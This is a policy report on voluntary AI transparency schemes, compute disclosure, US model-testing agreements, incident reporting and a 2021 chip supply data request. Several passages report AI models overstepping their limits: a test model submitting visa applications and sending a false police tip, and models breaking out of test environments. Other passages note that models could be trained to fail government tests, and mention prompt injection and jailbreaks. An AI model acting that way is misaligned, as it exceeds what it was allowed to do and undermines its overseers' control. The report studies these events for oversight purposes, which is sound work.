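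According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and must file again at least every 12 months. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for filing late, giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. Because staff do not verify the reports, the OECD will usually learn of an inaccuracy only if an outsider points it out.

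Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to take part when the scheme began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All 13 filed reports, although Amazon's appeared on 31 October 2025, more than six months after the deadline. The first round produced 25 reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not file. Neither did any Chinese developer, probably because the scheme is open only to organisations from countries that belong to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that have adopted the OECD's AI recommendation.

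The OECD revised the questionnaire for 2026 and sought reports from a wider range of organisations, including those that use AI models without training them. By 30 November it had published 35 reports. At least 15 of the original 25 organisations had filed again, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least nine had not, including the Japanese companies SoftBank and Preferred Networks, whose first reports dated from April 2025. The newcomers include RATP, which runs the Paris metro. The increase from 25 to 35 reports adds little to what governments know about frontier training.

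### How much the answers tell a reader

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports and found that large technology firms tended to have more advanced methods of evaluating risk. Several participants said that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what inside the company. The OECD's summary of the analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, acknowledges that the reports are sometimes hard to compare. Participants strongly opposed any ranking, which they thought would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part.

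*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an independent review by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), was more critical. It drew on 24 reports, a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, ten combined company policy with details of particular models, and one was mainly about a model. Companies described their red-team programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not distinguish existing safeguards from planned ones.

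Answers lacked detail partly because many questions asked only whether an organisation did something. A company could answer that it had a privacy policy without explaining what the policy required. Bogen and colleagues also found that companies under intense public scrutiny might give less detail, even though they had the staff to provide it, and refer readers to documents they had published elsewhere. Links make the reports less useful as a record, because a company can change the linked page later without filing anything new.

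The reports are much less complete than they appear from the OECD's check. Every question has an answer, but several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable", and about a third of the reports relied on references to their own earlier answers.

### How the Transparency Index scores developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on how much they have disclosed of what a well-informed outsider would want to know. Its 100 indicators, worth one point each, cover the resources used to build a company's main model, the model itself, and its use after release. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 89.4 percent of their 1,300 decisions. They settled the rest by discussion and then let the companies respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

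The index measures completeness and, through the companies that agree to take part, participation. It does not measure accuracy, because it awards points for disclosure. A company that published a false energy figure would score the same as one that published a true figure. In 2025, a company could even earn a point by stating that it did not have a figure and naming the supplier that did.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 | Source of the information |
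|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies wrote reports for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Seven companies wrote reports, and researchers compiled six |

The 17-point drop between 2024 and 2025 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to about 49. Most of the remaining drop came from a change in the companies covered, since the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only about 22. The researchers also replaced 55 of the indicators, made several others stricter and left nine unchanged.

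Participation fell more clearly. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers approached wrote reports, and in 2025 seven of 23 did. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Microsoft had filed with the OECD that spring. Unlike the OECD, the index gives scores, so Microsoft's choice is at least consistent with the dislike of rankings that the OECD recorded.

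### Compute, hardware and energy

Nine of the 2025 indicators are about computing. They ask for:

- the compute used in the final training run, and the total including experiments;
- how long the final run took;
- the type and number of chips, and who provided them;
- the energy and water used, and the carbon emitted;
- how the company divides its compute among its teams.

Companies disclosed 26 percent of this on average. IBM and Writer, a start-up that sells models to businesses, disclosed all of it. The other 11 averaged 12 percent, or about one indicator in nine. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each earned only one point, for naming themselves as the provider of their chips. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI earned no points.

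Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute and energy used in their final training runs, and neither was training at the frontier. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million and Writer put its own at $7–8 million, a tenth or less of what a frontier model can cost. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least about it. The 26 percent average therefore overstates disclosure by the developers that governments most want to understand.

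Some companies had disclosed more a year earlier. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported using 6 × 10^23 FLOP and gave a range for its energy use, but in 2025 it reported neither. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider, which it had previously identified as Microsoft. Meta had reported using 16,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for an earlier model, but for its Llama 4 models it gave the type of chip and the total hours without the number of chips. These omissions are better evidence of growing secrecy than the average score, because they do not depend on how the researchers rewrote their indicators.

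Wan and colleagues suggest that companies spending heavily on computing infrastructure see it as a competitive advantage and deliberately say little about it. They also link the withdrawals to AI changing from a research field into a commercial market. But they think such pressures explain only part of the pattern, since IBM disclosed everything in the same market. Business customers may encourage disclosure, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks and has reason to ask questions. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

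Google gave a more specific reason, telling the researchers that a FLOP figure, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data, could help competitors reconstruct its approach. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed both its compute, 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and its 1.2 trillion training tokens. Using the formula in the first section, dividing the compute by six times the number of tokens gives about 83 billion parameters, assuming that the model uses all of them for every token. A competitor with only the compute total could work out the product of model size and data, but would need to know one of them to find the other. Google's fear that other disclosures will reveal one of them is reasonable, but it is an argument against publishing the total, not against reporting it to a government in confidence.

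### What outsiders can estimate

When developers don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, outsiders try to estimate it. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates for individual models, which Wan and colleagues used to identify the most compute-intensive ones. Outsiders can use the same two methods as developers, but have to guess whatever the developer has not disclosed.

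Meta disclosed more than most of its rivals, yet an outsider still could not tell from its figures which of its models had to be notified. The company reported 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s for pre-training its Llama 4 models, but outsiders have to guess how fast the chips ran. At about half their peak speed, as in the European Commission's example, the total was about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. At 30 percent of peak, it was about 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The hours also cover more than one model, so each model's share was smaller than the total, though any training after pre-training would add to it.

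Anthropic and OpenAI did not disclose the number of chips or the length of the run, so estimates for their models rest on weaker evidence. Epoch AI's count of models above 10^23 FLOP illustrates the uncertainty, since nearly four in ten candidates were only possibly above that threshold.

A government that relies on public sources can still follow the general trend. At the growth rate given earlier, an estimate that is off by a factor of two misplaces a model by only about six months. But the same error makes it impossible to enforce a threshold against a company whose model is near the threshold. Public sources also reveal little about a model before its release, and nothing about one that a company trains in secret and doesn't release. Outside estimates are more useful as a check on confidential reports. If a company reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP and independent researchers estimated 4 × 10^25,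 officials would have good reason to ask for the company's calculations.

### Building norms or publishing what flatters

The case for voluntary reporting is that it creates good habits at little public cost, since no legislature has to pass a law and no agency has to enforce one. The OECD concluded from the first round that transparency was "becoming a norm, not an exception", and the index provides some evidence for this. When its researchers asked companies to write their own reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Reporting on the protection of model weights is another example. Of 16 companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, 11 had published nothing about their commitment to protect weights by the end of 2024, according to research that Wan and colleagues cite. In the 2025 index, which covers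 a somewhat different group, eight of 13 described their security measures, some of them for the first time.

The opposing view is that companies publish what makes them look good. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four published risk evaluations at release. Wan and colleagues observe that good results help sell a model, while admitting to risks may invite lawsuits. The OECD's optimism is also based on 20 organisations that chose to file, which is a poor sample for judging what is normal in the industry.

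The evidence supports one side on safety practices and the other on training compute. Companies now routinely describe their policies, committees and safety procedures, which takes little effort and reassures customers. They do not routinely publish their training compute. AI21 Labs published its total once and then stopped, and the only consequence was a lost point on a scorecard. A government that wants compute figures from every frontier developer will have to offer confidentiality, impose a legal duty to report, or do both.

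Neither scheme provides evidence about accuracy, so nobody knows how often the published answers are wrong. The European Commission could find out, at least for the largest models, by comparing what a company has published about a model's training with the technical documentation that the company must supply on request. A false answer in that documentation can lead to a fine.

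## Voluntary model access and incident reporting in Washington

Since 2023 the US government has learned about new AI models mainly by asking their developers for access. Officials who can test a model don't have to rely on the company's own account of what it can do, and that reliance is the main weakness of the public reports. But a test can't show how many operations the developer used to train the model, or whether the developer has begun training the next one.

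### From promises to testing agreements

Law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023. The companies promised to test models before release, protect unreleased weights and share information about risks with governments and each other. The promises had no legal force and set no form or deadline for reporting to the government. They did not cover training compute or planned runs. The government asked for that information in Executive Order 14110, three months after the first commitments.

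In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the government access to their models. The agreements were with a testing body in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST was to receive each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

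CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. On 5 May 2026, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers may supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This makes the tests more informative, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one.

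The centre has since changed its name, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes its agreements as voluntary. The agreements let officials test models that already exist. Officials would need a different kind of agreement to learn months ahead that a developer has booked the chips for a much larger model.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

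President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. A model that was dangerous only because it could help to design a pathogen would therefore not be covered.

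Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom it chooses together with the government. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by offering access one day before that release.

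The order does not mention training compute or planned training runs. The developer in the earlier European example must notify the European Commission by 15 March. If it plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 September, the order's 30-day window opens on 2 August, four and a half months after the European deadline. The developer could approach the US government sooner, but the order contains no request for earlier contact.

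Officials may still learn something about training during a review, as the Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. A related presidential memorandum of 5 June directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres. The service says this work could include sharing information, but does not describe a duty to report what is being trained there.

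The order offers companies less legal protection than the Defense Production Act (DPA) would. It says that access should be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, use and nondisclosure, which allows a use limitation but does not set one. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that wants to hold the government to those terms needs a separate agreement. The DPA's ban on disclosure covers information obtained under section 705, and a company that volunteers a model is not answering a section 705 demand. The Trade Secrets Act still applies to the officials who see the model.

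The order has no expiry date, but a later president can revoke it, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110. It also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that this leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking process will have.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that on 4 August the administration told a handful of technology companies it would not publish the text. The text was still secret in September, and neither the government nor the companies had to release review results or name the participants, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI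 submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them to avoid the review. A foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the United States fears most and which abilities its testers would probably miss. Companies also need assurance that the government will not reveal details of unreleased products. The Ethical Tech Project, a non-profit that promotes responsible use of technology, accepts that national security requires some secrecy.

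The Ethical Tech Project (2026) objects that the government has hidden the rules as well as the tests. It sets out ten principles for a legitimate review, including public thresholds, time limits, due process for developers and a separation between the security review and "unrelated leverage". Michelle De Mooy, one of its advisers, argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) that developers should know what makes a model covered, how long a review can last and how to appeal. If a review exceeds its time limit, she argues, the developer should be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

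None of this would reveal a classified test. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods secret. The comparison is imperfect because an exporter knows a product's key length from its design, whereas a developer has to test a model to learn its cyber ability. A precise public threshold for cyber ability might therefore reveal something about the tests, though a compute threshold would not. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, which would tell developers that a review may be coming before the classified tests begin.

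The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also asked the White House to publish the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has "a right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is". Even under a voluntary scheme, companies deciding whether to take part need to know what the government believes it could do if they refuse.

Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they know too little about the framework. New companies are the most likely to be left out, and the government already knows the least about them.

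### How voluntary was it?

A developer may cooperate because the law requires it, because officials might use a legal power against it if it refuses, or because cooperation is good for business. Washington used or considered all three kinds of pressure in 2026.

The clearest use of legal compulsion was an export-control order in June that made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as a requirement to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Cato Institute calls such use of export controls a "de facto" market ban. The order stopped Anthropic from supplying a product and did not make it answer questions, but it showed other developers how much the government could harm their business.

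Executive Order 14409 does not rule out another such ban. Its section on frontier models says that "nothing in this section" authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release, but this limits only that section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. A company can therefore decline a voluntary review and still face an export-control order on the same model.

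OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. The company limited access for two weeks before releasing the model more widely. De Mooy says the review process had no legal basis beyond government pressure, and that developers probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. De Mooy is inferring motives, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons for a gradual release. But there were no published rules on when the review began, what could extend it or what happened at the end, so OpenAI could not have known how long a delay it was accepting when it agreed to cooperate.

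The prospect of compulsion may also have contributed to the CAISI agreements of May. The day before CAISI signed them, Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was considering a government review process for new models. Officials had described some of the plans to executives from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the previous week. Google therefore signed knowing that a stricter scheme was possible, though it might have signed anyway.

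Commercial incentives are weaker but less likely to make companies resentful. A developer that has passed a government review can tell banks and hospitals so, and one that cooperates has a say in which partners get its model early. By August about 100 organisations had early access, according to De Mooy, but the government had not published the criteria for choosing them. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a stronger incentive, and in May it urged the government to award contracts only to large developers whose models had passed a security review, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Such a rule would matter a great deal to companies that sell to the government but very little to those that earn their money from consumers.

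The companies' cooperation in 2026 suggests that the government can get early access to models without a new law when it controls something the companies want, such as permission to sell abroad. The government hasn't tried to get compute figures this way. Because the companies were under pressure, their cooperation is poor evidence of what they would share without it.

### The September Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the term does not imply that a model is more capable than humans.

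Crowell & Moring describes four commitments. Each company will adopt internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, set up a team to check that the controls work, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the team and the auditor, both of which report to it. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining unauthorized access to systems. None of the commitments requires a company to report anything to the government.

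President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to Crowell & Moring, the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. It also says the signatories will meet regularly to set standards. The firm warns that this may raise antitrust concerns because rivals would be agreeing on how to run their businesses.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could nevertheless make some of the promises enforceable. According to the Cato Institute, the commission may act against a company that publicly promises controls and does not adopt them. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order. The Accord contains no promise to report incidents to the government, so a company that did not disclose one would not be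 breaking the Accord.

### Is incident reporting compulsory?

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, a defence under secretary; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

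Its first test came within days, when Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. Relaying a report by Axios, Aydogan (2026) writes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the force responded by calling government notification and repair of the harm a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. A week later the force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

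The task force did not name a penalty or an enforcement mechanism. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted in September that Congress had not passed a law defining an AI incident or setting out how companies must report one. The final version of the framework under Executive Order 14409 had no process for public incident reporting either. As De Mooy explains, even an executive order can't create new duties or penalties unless it relies on powers a statute already grants, and a task force's statement has no greater legal effect.

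Several existing laws could put pressure on a developer, but each has a gap.

| Power | What the government could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the DPA | Demand answers about an incident or about training | Fine a company more than $10,000 for refusing, under the present law |
| Export controls | Restrict supply of a model | Punish silence about an incident as such |
| Consumer protection law | Act against broken public promises | Enforce a promise that the company never made |
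| Computer crime law | Prosecute unlawful intrusions | Prosecute a developer merely for reporting late |

Section 705 fits best, because the Commerce Department could use it to order developers to report every incident that bears on national defence. The force did not cite section 705 in the statement that Aydogan describes.

Clayton's remarks suggest that the legal duty did not yet exist. In a television interview on 17 October, he said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that developers were responsible for what their products did. But MeriTalk (2026) reports that the force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements. The force had not discussed any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting two days earlier, according to a White House account that Stan cites. So the October statement is best understood as a threat to use other powers against companies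 that stay silent. Developers have good reason to take it seriously after what happened to Anthropic in June, but they can't look up what they must report, by when or to whom.

### Why the notices were late

In July an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The police complained that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report the incident.

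Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew that anything had happened, so a legal deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, could have shortened it by only days. To shorten it further, a developer would have to monitor its models more closely during tests or check its records sooner. A rule could require either, but a deadline that runs only from discovery slightly favours companies that look less carefully, because their deadlines start later.

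The State Department learned about the visa applications after a similar delay, in October. Anthropic's model had submitted one in May and 19 in August. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other companies often took weeks or months to disclose that models had broken out of test environments, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found the incidents. The incidents found by researchers are the most worrying for a government that relies on self-reporting, because nobody knows how many others the researchers missed.

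Late notice matters most to the organisation affected. If a model has entered a hospital's computer system, the hospital needs to know at once so that it can check its records, whereas a federal agency looking for patterns across the industry can wait a few days. A reporting rule therefore needs to specify who must warn the victim. Clayton said the force had told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and prevent a repeat.

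### What the October guidance counts as an incident

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. This definition is much broader than those in California's law, most of which require death, injury or a catastrophe.

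The guidance also covers near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It provides channels for sharing both incidents and near misses with the three agencies, and recommends that companies preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and find the cause before restarting the system. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, but those that kept such logs would also find incidents sooner, so it does more about the delay in Philadelphia than the force's warnings do.

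The definition excludes events caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The separate reporting system that Michael is building for the force is meant to include breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards through prompts. A developer might therefore have to classify events under two sets of definitions while still working out what went wrong. A single form that let the developer report an event before classifying it would avoid this.

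Hoefer points out that a candid report could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, which is why Kolt and colleagues proposed a safe harbour. The danger is greater in Washington because the FTC chairman helps lead the force asking for candid reports, and the force has not announced any limit on how the FTC could use them.

### From threats to incentives

By November the force was offering companies some protection. At a meeting on 12 November, officials urged agencies to limit AI companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that the companies would report serious ones. An administration official described the plan to Bloomberg, and the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk carried the report. The official said the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

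Reuters' account of the same meeting, which CNA published, differs on who would benefit. According to Reuters, the officials discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, could report weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The difference matters because legal protection for a bank attacked by an AI agent would not make the agent's developer more candid.

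Even the broader version would only partly protect developers. Federal agencies can decide not to bring their own cases, but without a law from Congress they can't stop lawsuits by private parties or state attorneys general. The time limit is also a problem, because a developer that discovers an incident in the eleventh month may need several more months to find the cause, and the protection could end before then.

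Prosecutors were preparing for more cases at the same time. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November to coordinate civil and criminal enforcement and be its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. On 3 December the department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the guidance emphasises monitoring and independent testing. It does not create a new offence. Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance efforts when they decide how to handle misconduct, so a developer has some reason to look for incidents even though no federal law requires it to report them.

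Also on 3 December, the force met the six signatories of the Accord and agreed dates with them. The companies are to appoint their internal teams and external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January as well.

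The task force may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could give its members a common form and deadline for reporting incidents, but its rules would not cover developers that did not join unless Congress made membership compulsory.

In November, Michael reported progress on national standards for incident reporting, but the dates agreed in December cover only audits, controls and board reviews. According to Stan, the force's 120 days began with its first meeting on 15 October, so it has until mid-February 2027 to recommend how the government should handle AI.

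## The 2021 request for semiconductor supply data

In September 2021 the US Commerce Department asked companies that make or buy semiconductors (computer chips) for data on their inventories, orders and production problems. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against companies that withheld data. The US government later combined requests and pressure similarly with AI developers, but there is a far better public record of the questions, refusals and results for the chip request.

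Chips were then so scarce that carmakers were closing plants and sending workers home. Suppliers suspected some customers of ordering two or three times what they needed, and customers complained that suppliers would not give them direct answers. Raimondo's department had spent months bringing the two sides together. Many companies still refused to give the government their business data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House weighs invoking defense law over chip shortage* (2021).

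### The questions and the route for confidential answers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), published on 24 September, contained 13 questions for companies that design, make or distribute chips and 13 for companies that use them. Both groups had 45 days to answer, until 8 November.

| Subject | Chipmakers and distributors | Chip users |
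|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yearly sales from 2019 to 2021 | Purchases in 2019 and 2021, and needs for the next six months |
| Stocks | Usual and current inventory, in days | Inventory in 2019 and now, in days |
| Delays | Waiting times in 2019 and now, for each stage of production | Waiting times in 2019 and now, and the share of production put off |
| Trading partners | The top three customers for each product with a large backlog, and their share of its sales | The share of orders bought through distributors |
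| Remedies | The one change that would most increase supply | The one change that would most increase purchases |

Asking both chipmakers and their customers let officials check the answers against each other. If a chipmaker reported that a carmaker bought a third of its output of some chip, and the carmaker reported small purchases and no stock, officials could see that the reports conflicted. But this worked only if chipmakers named their customers.

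Companies filed their answers on a public government website. A company that wanted to keep information confidential had to submit two versions of the form. It marked the full version "business confidential" and cited the law that justified confidentiality. It removed the confidential information from the other version, and BIS would publish only that one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies in its published request that it would protect proprietary information if they followed these steps. Its *Supporting Statement for Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, which it sent to the White House to get the form approved, also promised protection in one place, but said in another that there were "no assurances of confidentiality" and that the public could see everything. The contradiction may have been careless drafting, but it could have helped someone seeking the data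 under FOIA, because the Supreme Court's test for confidential information refers to an assurance of privacy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2021) cites only an executive order on supply chains as legal authority for the request. Because the bureau did not invoke section 705 of the DPA, that section's ban on disclosure probably did not cover the answers.

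### The threat

Raimondo made the threat on 23 September, the day she announced the request. She told an interviewer that she did not want to compel anyone, but that "if they don't comply, then they'll leave me no choice". In October, according to Reuters' *U.S. says firms may meet chip data request* (2021), a department spokesperson said that compulsion would depend on how many companies took part and how good their data was. The statement gave companies a rough idea of what would satisfy the department but set no minimum.

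In the two weeks before the deadline, Raimondo called the heads of all the major chip producers, and each promised to comply. She still repeated the threat on deadline day, according to Bloomberg's *All major chipmakers pledge to give U.S. requested data*, and again in January, after she had received the companies' answers.

### Customer secrets

The question about customers caused the most trouble. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs, had more than half of the world market for such work. Its general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said that the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). South Korea's trade ministry complained that the request was vast and covered many operational secrets. Two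 weeks later, the country's trade minister told parliament that companies were preparing to submit whatever their contracts and domestic law allowed.

Non-disclosure agreements gave the chipmakers a strong argument against full disclosure, because the information was partly their customers' to protect. Paul Triolo of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told National Public Radio that the department had agreed to let chipmakers name the type of company they sold to instead of the company itself (Northam, 2021).

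The filings from TSMC and South Korea's Samsung contained no information about specific customers. Samsung said it had consulted the department before filing. SK Hynix, also South Korean, held talks with the department too and said its answers were consistent with keeping its clients' trust. The department therefore got filings from companies that had objected loudly, but it gave up much of its ability to check sellers' answers against buyers'.

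Cloud providers would have the same difficulty if a government asked which AI developers rent their chips. A developer asked to report its own training compute has less of an excuse to withhold it, since the figure is its own secret rather than a customer's.

### What the department learned

BIS had expected about 100 replies. It received more than 150, including some from nearly every major chip producer, according to the Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published on 25 January 2022. Buyers' median demand for the chips they highlighted was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019, and their median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. A factory with five days of chips has to stop if an overseas supplier closes for two or three weeks, as several had during the pandemic.

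The inventory figure covers only the products that buyers found hardest to get, so it does not show how low stocks were across the market. It was still useful for finding the worst shortages. The department traced these to particular kinds of chip, including older designs used in cars and medical devices, and concluded that the main constraint was a lack of factory capacity. That conclusion also suited the administration, which was asking Congress for $52 billion to support American chip production, and the department argued for the money in the same document.

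The department called the quality of the information high but admitted that some companies had not replied and others had given less complete answers than their peers. Raimondo said that in a few cases officials "didn't really get what we needed" and would approach those companies one by one (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). She would not say which companies had complied. Outsiders cannot calculate a response rate because the request was open to any interested company and the department did not publish a list of those it expected to answer.

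Raimondo also said that the survey showed no evidence of hoarding. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, since a company with a secret stockpile had little reason to report it and the missing customer names made hoarding harder to detect. BIS had budgeted six hours of officials' time for each reply, enough to read a form and enter the numbers but not to audit a multinational's inventory. It estimated that companies would need only four hours to complete the form, which was probably far too low for a large chipmaker that had to gather several years of figures on many products.

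The request worked as a quick survey. The department published its results four and a half months after BIS asked the White House for permission. But BIS had designed the request as a "one time only" collection, so it could not show whether inventories recovered in 2022.

### How the government clears a questionnaire

BIS needed permission under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law meant to spare the public from unnecessary federal forms. An agency must get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before it puts identical questions to ten or more "persons", a term that includes companies, even if answering is voluntary. The detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), exempt general invitations to comment. But BIS required companies to use a standard form with specific questions about their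 business, so it still needed approval even though it called the answers "public comments".

Clearance normally takes three to four months, long enough for a developer to finish a large training run. The agency publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days, then submits the form to OMB, which allows at least another 30 days for comments and has 60 days to decide.

An agency can ask for emergency clearance if it needs the information sooner than the normal process allows and following that process would probably cause public harm, or if something unexpected has happened. BIS asked for emergency clearance on 9 September 2021, arguing that the shortage was idling factories. It requested a decision by 20 September and gave the public two days to comment. Under the U.S. Code, an emergency collection can last at most 180 days. Congress doubled the limit from 90 days in 1996, but the regulation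 still gives the old figure. Either limit is long enough for a one-off request, but an ongoing reporting requirement needs ordinary clearance.

OMB can approve a form for no more than three years at a time, so a quarterly AI report would need repeated approval even if the law authorizing it never expired. The agency can keep using the form while OMB considers the renewal. Agencies also need a special justification to demand reports more often than quarterly or written answers in under 30 days. BIS's AI proposal called for quarterly reports and allowed 30 days for written answers, the most it could demand without that justification. An agency that asks for trade secrets must also show OMB that it has procedures to protect them.

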